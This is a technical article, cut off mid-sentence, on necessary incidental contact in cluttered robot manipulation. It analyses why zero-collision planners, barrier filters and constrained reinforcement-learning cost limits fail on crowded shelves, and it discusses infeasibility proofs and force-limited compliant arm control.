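# Necessary incidental contact in cluttered and nonprehensile robot manipulation

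## Reaching, pushing and clearing among other objects

In a factory, engineers can clear the space around a robot arm. On a kitchen shelf or in a warehouse, objects stand close together, hide one another and leave the arm little room, so a robot reaching for one object often touches others. This contact can be harmless, but it can also break fragile objects such as glasses.

The target is the object the robot is instructed to reach, grasp or move. Everything else in the scene, loose or fixed, is a non-target object.

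### Three tasks

Reaching to the back of a full shelf is the clearest case of necessary contact. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (Brouwer, Citron and colleagues, 2025) reports that in such scenes there is "almost never a contact-free path" to the target. The experiments used a real cabinet shelf measuring 38 cm by 53 cm, with 32 cm of headroom. A red tea box or can stood at the back, and 25 to 28 other objects covered 42% to 52% of the shelf's area. A robot arm had two minutes to bring out the red object, using a slender tool that carried a suction cup and a small camera.

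Other objects are within easy reach, but the gripper cannot pick them up. They may be too large or too heavy, as Stüber, Zito and Stolkin (2019) note in *Let's Push Things Forward*, a survey of robot pushing, and robots for mines or the moon often carry no gripper at all. The robot then has to push, slide or tilt the object, which roboticists call nonprehensile manipulation. Zhou and Held (2022), in *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, used a flat box on a table that was too wide to grip from above. To grip it from the side, one finger would have to pass through the tabletop, so the robot must move the box first. *Dexterous Non-Prehensile Manipulation for Ungraspable Object via Extrinsic Dexterity* (2025) describes a robot hand that pushes such objects to a wall or to the table's edge before grasping them. At a wall, it has to leave a gap wide enough for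 its fingers.

The third task is clearing clutter to expose a target. *Mechanical Search* (2019) named the problem and studied it in bins. The robot grasps, lifts by suction or pushes one object after another until it extracts the target, runs out of time or has no promising move left. In *SCOUT*, Raj and Xiao (2026) studied the problem on simulated shelves with 8 to 16 objects, where objects in the front row hide the target. Their robot may make up to twelve moves, each of which shifts one object left, right or back, or pulls it forward. In the task they call Reveal, a run succeeds when the target is visible and accessible.

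### The shelf scene

In a hypothetical example, a jar stands at the back of a shelf, behind a carton and a wine glass. The gap between the carton and the glass is 8 cm wide, but the gripper needs 11 cm. The shelf above and the side walls block every other route. To reach the jar, the robot therefore has to widen the gap by at least 3 cm by moving the carton, the glass or both.

| | Carton | Wine glass |
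|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.5 kg | 0.15 kg |
| Half-width along the push, or base radius | 4.5 cm | 3.5 cm |
| Friction coefficient with the shelf | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Height at which the gripper touches | 10 cm | 10 cm |

With a friction coefficient of 0.4, an object slides when the sideways force on it reaches 0.4 times its weight. The arrangement resembles one in *IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025), where a robot has to reach a spice jar past a toy bear and a wine glass.

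### Four kinds of contact

Ling and colleagues use "contact" only for cases where some part of the robot touches a non-target object. This excludes touching the target, as when the fingers close on a jar, which no sensible rule forbids.

Incidental contact occurs when a robot, or something it is moving, touches a non-target object and touching that object is not the goal. For example, the back of the hand may push a carton a few centimetres as the robot reaches for a jar. In *Going In Blind*, Thomasson, Roberge and colleagues (2022) observe that people do this all the time in kitchen cabinets, reaching for what they want and letting the things in the way shift without planning where each one ends up. Most robot touch sensors cover the fingertips, but a reaching hand may meet obstacles most often on its back and sides, so Thomasson and colleagues put sensors there as well.

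In deliberate clearing, a robot moves the obstacle in a separate action. Raj and Xiao's robot, for example, pulls a front-row object forward because the target is behind it.

The remaining kind is the use of a fixed surface, as in Zhou and Held's work with a flat box. Their gripper presses one finger against the side of the box and pushes it into the wall of a bin until the box turns and can be grasped. Roboticists call this extrinsic dexterity, meaning the use of the environment to do what the hand can't do alone. The robot learned to do this even though nothing in the training rewarded touching the wall. In simulation, it reached a 100% success rate with the walls in place. Without them it never succeeded and pushed the box off the table, so a rule against touching fixed things would have removed the only method that training found. On a physical arm, the success rate was 78% across various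 objects.

Contact can also pass from one object to the next. If the gripper pushes the carton into the glass, the glass may fall although the robot never touched it. This too counts as incidental contact, since the robot is moving the carton. *PushWorld* (Kansky, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2023) presents more than 200 puzzles in which any object can push any other, in chains of any length. Real chains also transmit force back to the robot. A row of loose objects gives way easily until the last one meets a wall, and then it hardly moves. Brouwer and colleagues show a case where objects jam against the cabinet's left wall and the force on the robot's tool rises sharply.

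The boundaries between these kinds are blurry. In PushWorld, a single object can serve as an obstacle, then as a tool and then as the thing to be moved. Stüber and colleagues imagine a household robot that reaches for milk at the back of a fridge and gently pushes yoghurts and jam jars aside to make a corridor, which is reaching, pushing and clearing at once. The robot hand in *ClutterDexGrasp* (2025), a system for grasping from piles, nudges covering objects aside as part of one learned movement that ends in the grasp. One workable test is whether the plan specifies where the obstacle should end up. If it does, the robot is clearing, but if the obstacle may end up anywhere harmless, the contact is incidental. The test doesn't work for learned systems that have no explicit plan to inspect, so an observer can only judge those by how the movement looks.

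Incidental contact also fits badly into the usual division of a manipulation task. Kansky and colleagues describe the task as alternating between transit, when only the robot moves, and transfer, when the robot controls the motion of one or more objects. When the back of the hand shoves the carton, the carton moves but the robot doesn't control where it goes, so the shove is neither transit nor transfer.

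### Planners, costs, policies and filters

A motion planner is a program that searches for a path from the robot's present position to a goal. It works with configurations, which are complete lists of the arm's joint positions and so determine where every part of the arm is. *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2011) describes the task as driving the robot from start to goal while it obeys the rules of the environment, such as not colliding with obstacles.

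The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a widely used family of planners that draw configurations at random and run a collision check on each. The check returns yes or no depending on whether the configuration is collision-free. The planner keeps the free configurations and joins neighbours when the motion between them passes the same check. The joined configurations form a network or a tree, and any chain in it from start to goal is a valid path. On the shelf, every configuration that puts an 11 cm gripper into an 8 cm gap fails the check, so the planner never finds a path through the gap.

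A planner can replace this veto with a numerical penalty for collisions. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 whenever the robot touches a non-target object and 0 otherwise, and the planner looks for the path with the lowest total. This version penalizes a brush against the carton as much as a blow to the glass.

Many newer robots run a policy, a learned function from sensor readings to the next movement, instead of searching for a path. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, guided by a reward, which is a number given at each step. Zhou and Held's reward had two parts. One depended on how far the gripper was from the desired grasp, and the other penalized any part of that grasp that lay below the tabletop. When they removed the penalty, the gripper was more likely to get stuck close to the box without turning it.

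A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. According to *VISOR* (2026), a paper on testing robots with VLMs, developers typically train these models on internet-scale collections of pictures with matching text. Ling and colleagues use a VLM to rate, from a photograph of the shelf, how well each object would tolerate a knock.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns images and a written instruction into robot motion. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, reserve the term for systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes those that pick from a fixed menu of skills. Raj and Xiao's planner is therefore not a VLA model, even though it uses a language model to propose which objects to move. Kawaharazuka and colleagues trace VLA models from RT-1, which learned from 130,000 recorded episodes of 700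 tasks, through RT-2, which started from a pretrained VLM, to recent models such as π0.5. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that most VLA models learn by imitation, with training that raises the probability of whatever action the human demonstrator took. This training includes no collision cost, so what a model learns about touching cartons comes from how the demonstrators treated them.

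A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) gives the cost a place. The ordinary Markov decision process behind reinforcement learning consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. The constrained version adds a cost c for each step and a cost limit d, and asks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d,

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t and E is the average over many runs. (Many versions also give later steps less weight.) The word "average" matters. Suppose a run costs 1 if the robot touches something and 0 if it does not. With d = 0.2, a policy may then touch something in one run out of five, and the limit says nothing about how bad that one run is. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the CMDP to VLA models, with a reward of 1 or 0 for the task and a separate collision cost. Its scoring is stricter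 than an average, since a run counts as a safe success only if the robot finishes the task with no collision cost whatever.

A barrier filter sits between the policy and the motors. It uses a function h of the robot's state, which *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) defines as positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. If the policy's command would make h fall too fast, the filter replaces it with the closest command that would not. The usual condition is dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant. For example, if h is the distance between gripper and glass and α is 2 per second, the gripper may approach the glass at up to 10 cm per second when it is 5 cm away, at up to 2 cm per second when it is 1 cm away, and not at all at zero distance.

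The method is older than VLA models. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, uses it to keep a walking robot on a row of stepping stones. Researchers now put such filters on top of VLA models. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) raised the collision avoidance rate of π0.5 from 23.1% to 91.2% on a simulated benchmark, and task success also rose. The rise in task success suggests that most of the test scenes left the robot a collision-free path, which the shelf scene does not. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the VLA model's internal signals to identify the target object and treats the rest of the scene as obstacles, so it would try to keep the robot from touching either the carton or the glass.

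### Why collision-free motion became the default

*Manipulation in Clutter with Whole-Arm Tactile Sensing* (Jain, Killpack and colleagues, 2013) criticizes manipulation research for often treating unintended contact as a failure of the system. Researchers have practical reasons for doing so. A collision check needs only the shapes and positions of the arm and the obstacles, and cameras and joint sensors supply most of that information. The check is also a self-contained module, so the same planner works for different robots and rooms.

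A path that touches nothing also has the advantage of leaving every object in place, so the map from the start of the search is still correct at the end. Once objects can move, the planner has to track them. Each loose object on a shelf adds at least three numbers to the problem, two for its position and one for its rotation. Twenty-five objects add at least 75, on top of the six or seven for the joints of a typical arm.

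Predicting how a pushed object will move is harder still. It requires knowing the object's mass, its shape, its friction with the surface and how its weight is spread over that surface. Stüber and colleagues note that the last of these is generally unknown, and that the friction forces are indeterminate without it. Matthew Mason nevertheless showed in the 1980s that the direction of the push and the object's centre of friction are enough to determine which way the object will turn. Later work could only put bounds on how fast it turns.

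*Omnipush* (2019), a dataset of real pushes, includes a round object that the robot pushed in three ways with five different distributions of weight inside. The paths differed even after averaging over ten pushes, although the shape was the same each time, and the object was more likely to turn off a straight line when the extra weight was near the pusher. Vision alone hardly reveals how the weight is distributed. An object's size can also be a poor guide to its total weight. Among the household objects that Thomasson and colleagues tested, a cardboard cylinder 61 mm wide weighed 170 g and a salt shaker 68 mm wide weighed 910 g.

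Touch would settle many of these questions, since a light push quickly shows whether an object moves. Jain and colleagues point out that without contact, a robot has little means of finding out whether it can bend an object or move it out of the way. A robot that avoids all contact therefore never gathers the information it needs to identify harmless contacts.

Likewise, in the shelf scene, a collision check needs only the 8 cm gap and the 11 cm gripper. Predicting how the carton responds when the gripper presses on it requires the other numbers. Its mass and friction determine the force at which it starts to slide, and its half-width, its friction and the height of the contact determine whether it slides or tips. A camera can estimate the carton's width but cannot measure its half-kilogram mass, because a nearly empty carton looks the same from outside as a full one.

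## When contact cannot be avoided, and why a zero-collision rule then fails

A scene is contact-necessary for a given robot if the robot cannot complete its task there without incidental contact. This is the case when every continuous path from the arm's starting configuration to one that grasps the target passes through a configuration in which the robot touches a non-target object or comes closer to it than a chosen safety margin.

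### What necessity depends on

An 11 cm gripper cannot enter the 8 cm gap in the shelf scene, but a 6 cm wide suction tool would pass with 1 cm to spare on each side, which makes the shelf an ordinary collision-free problem for that tool. But a slim tool doesn't always help. Brouwer and colleagues used one, and their shelves still almost never had a contact-free path.

A safety margin can cancel the advantage of the slim tool. If the controller has to keep the tool 1.5 cm away from everything, the tool needs 9 cm of space and the planner rejects the gap. Jain and colleagues illustrate the effect with a one-joint arm beside an obstacle. The arm can swing least when it must keep a margin, further when it may touch the obstacle, and furthest when it may push the obstacle. If contact is necessary only because of the margin, an engineer can avoid it by reducing the margin, but no margin setting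 can make up the gripper's 3 cm shortfall.

Whether the robot can avoid incidental contact also depends on which actions it is permitted. If it may pick up the carton and put it down elsewhere, it can reach the jar without incidental contact, because it touched the carton on purpose. A rule that counts every touch of a non-target object forbids this too. The robot can't always clear the way first, however. Jain and colleagues give the example of several plants in front of the goal. The robot may be unable to bend them aside one at a time without permanently damaging them, so the arm has to press against several at once while it reaches.

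The robot's limited knowledge can also prevent it from guaranteeing a collision-free path. Suppose the gap were 12 cm wide, enough for the gripper, but the camera could misplace each object by 1 cm. The gap would then need to be 13 cm wide for the robot to be certain of missing both objects. Hidden space can also make a guarantee impossible. If a planner treats the unseen space behind the carton as occupied, it finds no path to the jar, but if it treats that space as empty, the arm may hit something.

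Finally, a tightly specified task leaves fewer ways to avoid contact. *Close&Safe* (Singh, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studies arms that must move a tool along a prescribed line, as in wiping a table. An arm with seven joints can swing its elbow while its hand stays still, so it can usually reach each point on the line in many configurations. The paper calls an obstacle's interference reducible at a point if at least one of those configurations is collision-free, and irreducible otherwise. Where interference is irreducible, the robot leaves the line, goes round the obstacle and rejoins the line as early as it can. In three simulated cleaning tasks, this preserved 59.5% of the line on average, against 45.6% for competing methods that also avoided every collision. Skipping part of the line makes sense when wiping a table, because the rest still gets wiped, but a robot reaching for a jar gains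 nothing from completing only part of the reach.

In reaching, the difficulty tends to come at the end, because the route can bend around obstacles but the gripper has to open, descend and close at the target. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) observes that when an obstacle stands next to the target, collisions occur in this last movement even if the route was collision-free. Its system then considers the approach directions that keep clear of the obstacle and chooses the one farthest from it, but on the shelf there is no such direction. Saxena and Likhachev (2023), in *Planning for Complex Non-prehensile Manipulation Among Movable Objects*, report a similar problem with their own earlier planner. It assumed that the arm could get close to the target without touching anything, which was easily violated on the crowded shelves of their later experiments.

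### Failed searches and shortcuts

Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025), in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility*, warn against treating a planner's timeout as proof that no path exists. Planners that sample configurations at random are typically "probabilistically complete", which means that if a path exists, the chance of finding one approaches 100% as the running time grows. If no path exists, these planners run until they hit a time limit.

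A planner may time out even when a collision-free path exists, as one experiment by Thomas and colleagues illustrates. A four-joint arm had to reach a block inside a shelf, but two other blocks closed off every path to it. Removing one of them opened a narrow passage. A standard planner, RRT-Connect, then needed about 120 seconds on average to find a path, compared with under 3 seconds in an easier scene. With a one-minute limit, it would probably time out on both versions of the shelf, although only the first requires contact.

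Narrow passages are slow to find because random configurations seldom land in them. Tsao, Solovey and Pavone (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Probabilistic Roadmaps via ε-nets*, calculated how many samples a planner needs before success is guaranteed. For a five-dimensional maze with each dimension scaled to run from 0 to 1 and corridors 0.01 wide, the guarantee requires at least 9.2 billion samples, and the resulting network would be too large for a modern computer to store.

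Contact can also be convenient without being necessary. Saxena and Likhachev point out that pushing an object aside often takes less time and energy than picking it up and placing it elsewhere. Since both options touch the obstacle, a clearer example would be a shelf where the robot can either take a long, awkward route around the glass without touching anything or a short one that brushes the carton. A zero-collision rule would slow the robot there but would not prevent it from completing the task. So an experiment in which pushing makes a robot faster is not evidence that the robot needed to push.

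### Proving that no path exists

If every configuration that grasps the jar collides with something, contact is unavoidable. Otherwise, a proof must use geometry to show that every possible motion from start to goal involves a collision. For an arm with two joints, the configurations form a flat map with one joint's angle on each axis, and each obstacle becomes a forbidden region on that map. If these regions join into an unbroken ring around the goal, no collision-free path can reach the goal from outside.

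With more joints, the map has more dimensions and the ring becomes a closed surface. Li and Dantam (2024), in *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, define an infeasibility proof as a surface of this kind that lies entirely inside the forbidden region, with the start on one side and the goal on the other. Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, explain why such a surface proves that no collision-free path joins the start and the goal. Any path between them has to cross the surface, and so has to enter the forbidden region.

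The hard part is finding the surface. Thomas and colleagues divide the range of each joint into equal steps, treat each combination of steps as a cell in a grid, and assume at first that every cell is free. Their program picks cells at random, marks the ones in which the arm collides, and checks after each batch whether the marked cells separate the start from the goal. If the second link hits something, the arm is in collision wherever the later joints are, so the program saves work by marking all of those cells without checking them. On the shelf with two blocks, the program took 28 seconds with steps of 10° and 136 seconds with steps of 5°.

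Li and Dantam instead train a classifier to separate sampled configurations that connect to the start (or the goal) from all the others. The boundary between the two groups is a candidate surface. Their algorithm cuts this boundary into small pieces and checks that each one lies in the forbidden region. If it finds free points on the boundary, it adds them to the samples and retrains the classifier.

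Both methods need far more computation as joints are added. With 10° steps over a full turn, a four-joint arm has 1.7 million cells and a seven-joint arm has 78 billion. Halving the step multiplies the seven-joint count by 128, to about ten trillion. Li and Dantam note that motion planning is PSPACE-hard. No known method for such problems stays fast as they grow.

The published running times are consistent with this. Rath and colleagues needed 3 to 7 seconds for arms with four joints and 82 to 261 seconds for arms with five. With six joints, their program ran out of graphics-card memory. Li and Dantam averaged just under a minute on each of two six-joint scenes, one of which involved reaching into a shelf. The arm in the shelf scene has seven joints, but they locked one, which weakens the result because a path that is impossible with the joint locked may exist once it can move. They expect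 more powerful graphics cards to make seven joints practical but did not test this.

Thomas and colleagues obtained proofs for arms with six and seven joints in under 50 seconds. In both scenes the third link was the part that could not get past, so they could ignore the later joints and search only three dimensions. This shortcut doesn't help in the shelf scene, where the part that doesn't fit is the gripper, at the far end of the arm. A better one is to check whether a free-floating gripper, without the arm, could pass through the gap. If it can't fit through in any orientation, no arm can carry it through. Rath and colleagues mention earlier proofs of this kind for objects passing through narrow gates, but those proofs work only for particular shapes.

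A proof can also be wrong in either direction if its resolution is too coarse. Rath and colleagues show that too coarse a surface can close a narrow passage that is really open, so the program wrongly reports that no path exists. In a two-joint example from Thomas and colleagues, 10° steps gave the right answer, but with 30° steps the barrier between start and goal vanished and the program wrongly found them connected. The tests are also weak because both groups checked their proofs against a long timeout, treating a scene as truly impossible after an ordinary planner had run for at least half an hour without success.

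Tsao and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that may be more useful. If a planner uses enough well-spaced samples and still finds no path, then any path that exists comes closer to an obstacle than some known distance. This is nearly enough for a robot that has to keep a safety margin anyway, although the distance is measured in joint positions and has to be converted into centimetres at the gripper. The number of samples that suffices is again large, and in six dimensions it rises from 6.4 million for a distance of 0.1 to 567 million for 0.05.

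Because nobody knows in advance whether a path exists, Thomas and colleagues suggest running a planner alongside a program that tries to prove there is no path, and stopping when either finishes. Li and Dantam's program works the same way.

The method of Rath and colleagues also identifies the objects in the way, because it traces the edges of the forbidden patches directly and records which object causes each part of the edge. In their two-joint example, it identifies two round obstacles, and removing either one opens a path. On the shelf, it should identify the carton and the glass. The list is not always the shortest possible. Finding the fewest objects to remove is a separate and harder problem called minimum constraint removal, which *Revisiting the Minimum Constraint Removal Problem in Mobile Robotics* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2023) analyses.

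### Three ways of never reaching the jar

Suppose the shelf scene is contact-necessary and the robot must not touch anything except the jar. The result depends on how the engineers built the rule into the robot.

When every path requires contact, a planner that enforces the rule with a collision check correctly returns no path. But unless a separate program proves that no collision-free path exists, the planner returns the same message as when a search runs out of time, so the robot has no basis for choosing between searching longer and asking for help.

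If the rule is a barrier filter, the robot sets off and then stops short. With α at 2 per second, as in the earlier example, the filter begins to slow a gripper moving at 10 cm per second when it is 5 cm from the nearer obstacle. From then on the distance h shrinks as

h(t) = 5e^(−2t) cm,

which is 0.7 cm after one second and 0.1 cm after two. The distance never reaches zero, and the gripper never enters the gap.

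Even a better policy could not grasp the jar under this filter. If the wrist is thin enough to fit in the gap, the configurations in which the gripper holds the jar are also safe, but they are disconnected from the safe configurations where the arm starts. The arm moves continuously, so it would have to leave the safe set to reach the jar, and the filter guarantees that a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

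A filter can also stop a robot that has a safe route. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* considers a controller that would reach its goal from any starting point, with the goal inside the safe set. Adding the filter can create new resting points, all on the edge of the safe set, where the controller's command points straight out of the set and the filter removes all of it. Their position doesn't depend on α or the choice of h. For motion in a plane around a bounded obstacle, the number of these points is odd, so there is always at least one. Some are unstable, and a slight push sideways frees the robot, but others draw it in from all around. A robot stopping in front of an obstacle therefore doesn't prove that contact is necessary, just as a planner's timeout doesn't.

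If the rule is a cost limit of zero in a CMDP, the learner settles on doing nothing. Any policy that sometimes fetches the jar has an expected cost above zero, so no policy that meets the limit ever completes the task, and all the permitted policies earn a reward of 0. Standing still costs 0 in every run, so it meets the limit and is an optimal solution to the problem as the engineers wrote it. Because the constraint can be satisfied, the software reports no error, and a feasibility check alone will not reveal the problem.

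### What a positive limit allows

The obvious repair is to raise the cost limit d above zero. How much this helps can be worked out exactly. Suppose that every scene is contact-necessary and that each successful run includes at least one contact costing 1. In every run, then, the cost is at least as large as the success, which is 1 or 0. The same holds for the averages, so

success rate ≤ expected cost ≤ d.

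With d = 0.1, the robot can fetch the jar in at most one run out of ten, however well it has learned to push.

Most collections of scenes are mixed. Let q be the share that is contact-necessary. In the remaining share, 1 − q, the robot can succeed at no cost. In the contact-necessary scenes, successes can make up at most q of all runs, because there are no more such scenes than that, and at most d, because each one costs 1. Together this gives

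success rate ≤ (1 − q) + min(q, d).

For q = 0.4 and d = 0.1, the bound on the success rate is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. A robot that reaches it solves all the scenes with a free path and only a quarter of the others. Raising d raises the bound until d equals q, after which the limit no longer restricts the success rate.

The bound also shows how an average can hide the failure. With d = 0, the robot fails in every contact-necessary scene but can still succeed in 60% of runs overall, which may look like a respectable policy with room for improvement. Safe success in *SafeDojo* counts only runs without any collision cost, so it cannot exceed 60% on this collection either, even for a robot that moves the carton perfectly every time.

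### How the price of contact switches the policy

Learning programs often enforce a cost limit by maximising the Lagrangian, which is the reward minus a multiplier λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. After each round of training, they raise λ if the cost was above the limit and lower it, though never below zero, if the cost was under the limit.

Return to the case in which every scene needs contact, and let each success cost exactly 1 and each failure nothing. The success rate and the expected cost are then the same number p, and the Lagrangian is

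L = p − λ(p − d) = (1 − λ)p + λd.

The policy does not affect the last term. When λ is below 1, L grows with p, so the best policy always pushes through and p = 1. When λ is above 1, L shrinks as p grows, so the best policy never moves. When λ = 1, L equals d for every p. The intended solution, p = d, is therefore optimal only when λ = 1, where every other policy is equally good.

During training with d = 0.1, a policy that always pushes has a cost of 1, and λ rises by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Once λ passes 1, the policy stops moving, its cost is 0, and λ falls by an amount proportional to 0.1. In the long run, the policy stands still for nine rounds for every round it pushes. The average cost over training is the required 0.1, but engineers who stop training at an arbitrary moment have a nine-in-ten chance of getting a policy that never moves. Real learners change their policies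 gradually, so they alternate less sharply, but the Lagrangian still favors pushing when λ is low and standing still when λ is high.

With d = 0, the multiplier λ rises whenever the robot succeeds and can never fall, because the cost cannot be negative. Once λ has passed 1, the learner stays at p = 0 permanently.

Early in training, the policy gives up at a much lower price. Suppose an attempt to push through succeeds only with probability s and costs 1 either way. If the robot makes an attempt in a share a of its runs, then

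L = as − λ(a − d) = a(s − λ) + λd,

and the switch comes at λ = s. For a robot that still fails in nineteen attempts out of twenty, a price of 0.05 is enough to end its attempts. It then gets no more of the practice that would have raised s. The bound tightens as well, since the robot can attempt at most a share d of its runs and so succeeds in at most sd of them. For s = 0.05 and d = 0.1, that is one run in 200.

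These formulas describe an idealised learner, and a real one may find a compromise they leave out, such as pushing only in the scenes where pushing is most likely to work. In a mixed collection of scenes, the switch affects only those that require contact, so the robot keeps solving the others and the training curve may look healthy throughout.

### What a 0-or-1 cost leaves out

Even with a well-chosen limit, a 0-or-1 cost can lead the robot to choose the more harmful contact. Nudging a carton and toppling a glass count the same, so a learner with d = 0.1 can use its whole allowance on toppling the glass, and will do so if that is the quicker way to the jar.

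If the penalty applies only once per run, a robot that brushes the carton incurs all of it. It can then sweep everything else off the shelf without further penalty, so the constraint no longer gives it any incentive to be careful.

A penalty for every time step in contact grows with the length of the contact, but duration is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the controller works in steps of 0.05 seconds and the penalty is 1 per step. If the robot gently pushes the carton aside at 2 cm per second, moving it 3 cm takes 1.5 seconds, or 30 steps, and adds a penalty of 30.

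The robot could also hit the carton and let it slide. To slide a distance x against friction, an object needs a starting speed of √(2μgx), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.4 and x = 3 cm, the speed is about 49 cm per second. If the blow lasts a hundredth of a second, it falls within one step and the penalty is 1.

| | Slow push | Short strike |
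|---|---|---|
| Distance the carton moves | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| Greatest speed of the carton | 2 cm/s | 49 cm/s |
| Approximate force | 2 N | 25 N |
| Steps in contact | 30 | 1 |
| Cost per step in contact | 1 | 1 |
| Total cost | 30 | 1 |

The strike moves the carton just as far with about twelve times the force, but it incurs one thirtieth of the penalty. A program that checks for contact only once per step may miss the strike and assign no penalty.

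The penalty weight λ systematically favors striking the carton over pushing it slowly. A successful slow push earns 1 − 30λ, which is positive only when λ is below about 0.033, while a successful strike earns 1 − λ, which is positive until λ reaches 1. Between these values, the learner does best by striking the carton. A fixed limit has the same effect. With d = 0.1, a robot that only pushes slowly can succeed in at most one run out of 300, while a robot that strikes can succeed in up to one out of ten.

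A per-step cost also penalises harmless contact. If the robot's forearm rests against the carton for three seconds while the fingers close on the jar, the cost rises by 60, even if the carton never moves.

### The case for strict avoidance

A ban on contact still has advantages, and the first is that compliance is easy to check. Predicting the outcome of a push takes a physics simulation, which according to Saxena and Likhachev requires much more computation than a collision check.

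Robots can also enforce a ban on contact at high speed, even with as many objects as an ordinary shelf holds. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) models a robot arm as 21 spheres and the clutter on a table as up to 50 more. Each pair of robot and clutter spheres adds one constraint to a barrier filter. The filter handled more than 400 constraints while updating the motor commands 1,000 times per second. In a simpler mode that controls only velocity, it handled more than 1,000 constraints at over 100 updates per second.

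Such controllers can resist even a person who steers the arm towards a collision. In an experiment in *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), an operator tried to sweep a robot's hand into traffic cones. The commanded path went 6 cm into a cone, but a controller that penalises predicted collisions kept the hand at least 18 cm away. That distance was measured from a reference point in the hand, so the real gap was smaller. This protection is useful near a traffic cone, but it would also keep the robot out of an 8 cm gap that its gripper could fit into.

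Some objects should not be touched at all. In one of Saxena and Likhachev's scenes, a robot has to retrieve a can from behind a box of milk and a tub of yoghurt, with a glass of juice nearby. The robot may push the milk and the yoghurt, but neither the robot nor anything it pushes may touch the glass. Jain and colleagues accept that strict avoidance is sometimes right, but they consider such situations rare and argue that even glassware on a shelf can tolerate low forces. They assume that the robot can feel contact along its whole arm and keep the force low. A robot without such sensors could not tell when it was pressing too hard, so a ban on touching the glass is safer.

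The objection to a zero-collision rule is therefore mainly that it covers everything on the shelf. If the rule covers only the glass, the robot can still push the carton aside, provided the carton has 3 cm of free space to move into. Saxena and Likhachev's planner starts with a quick test of whether rearranging objects could help. It deletes the movable objects from its model, keeps the forbidden ones and looks for a path. If the arm still cannot reach the target, pushing will not help. They also claim that a path in this reduced model means the full problem has a solution, but this can't hold when the shelf is so full that the displaced objects have nowhere to go.

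If the ban on contact covers both the carton and the glass, the robot should stay still, because leaving the jar on the shelf is less harmful than breaking the glass. It should report that it cannot reach the jar and name the objects in the way, so that a person can move one of them or lift the ban on the carton.

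## Limiting the force of contact

A robot that is allowed to push the carton still needs a rule for how hard to push. Jain and colleagues propose a limit on force. Their main assumption is that, for a given robot and environment, contact below some force carries no penalty. For example, an arm that presses moderately against the branches of a bush is unlikely to significantly alter the bush or the arm.

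### Why light contact might be harmless

One reason to limit contact force is that a robot arm affects its surroundings mostly by pushing on them. It rarely matters whether the arm warms or cools what it touches, so the robot can limit most of the damage it could do by controlling its contact forces.

Jain and colleagues also argue by comparison with animals. People rest their forearms on the table while they eat, and raccoons reach into bird houses for eggs they can't see. Animals from small worms to mammals sense force over their whole bodies, and losing that sense is dangerous. In people with diabetes, loss of feeling in a foot is a strong risk factor for injuring it. The comparison is a good argument for soft, sensitive arms but a weaker one for the claim that light contact doesn't harm objects, because a raccoon, unlike a household robot, doesn't need to avoid knocking things over.

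The controller is attractive in practice because it needs little information in advance. It works by touch alone, without a camera or a map of the obstacles. An engineer supplies the force limits and a first guess at the stiffness of new contacts. So the arm can feel its way into the hidden space behind the carton, which a planner has to treat as either free or occupied.

### Soft joints and springs

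The controller consists of two loops. The inner one runs 1,000 times per second and makes each joint behave like a spring. If θ stands for the arm's actual joint angles and φ for a target posture, the motors produce the torque

τ = K(φ − θ),

plus some damping and whatever is needed to hold the arm up against gravity. K contains the stiffness of the joints. In simulation, Jain and colleagues set it between 15 and 30 newton-metres per radian, close to measured values for human arms. The settings on their physical robot were 400 to 1,000 times softer than the PUMA 560, a classic industrial arm.

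Soft joints limit the force that a mistake can produce. Suppose a joint with a stiffness of 15 newton-metres per radian presses the arm against a rigid post 30 cm from the joint. If the target posture lies 0.1 radians (about 6°) beyond the post, the torque is 1.5 newton-metres and the force on the post is 5 N. A joint 400 times stiffer would push with 2,000 N, if its motor were strong enough.

The outer loop runs 50 to 100 times per second and decides how to change the target posture. To do so, it needs to predict what each change will do to the contact forces. For each contact i, touch sensors on the arm measure the force fᵢ and its location. From the location and the joint angles, the controller computes a matrix Jᵢ, the Jacobian, which converts small joint movements into small movements of the point of contact. The transpose of the same matrix converts a force at that point into torques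 at the joints. If the arm moves slowly enough to ignore its inertia, the contact forces and the joint springs balance:

Σ Jᵢᵀfᵢ = K(φ − θ).

The controller also treats each contact as a spring of stiffness Kᵢ that pushes straight back at the arm, and ignores friction. A small joint movement Δθ therefore changes the force by

Δfᵢ = KᵢJᵢΔθ.

Combining the two equations gives the arm's response to a change Δφ in the target posture:

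Δθ = (K + Σ JᵢᵀKᵢJᵢ)⁻¹ K Δφ.

To apply the formula to the single joint above, suppose the rigid post is replaced by an object that gives 1 mm for every newton, a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. At 30 cm from the joint, this contact resists rotation with a stiffness of 1,000 × 0.3² = 90 newton-metres per radian, compared with the joint's 15. The arm therefore turns by only 15/(15 + 90), or one seventh, of any change in the target posture. If the target moves by 0.07 radians, the arm turns by 0.01 radians, which presses it 3 mm further into the object and raises the force by 3 N.

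### Three limits on force

At each step, the controller chooses the change in posture that brings the hand closest to where it should go next, on a straight line to the goal. In symbols, it minimises

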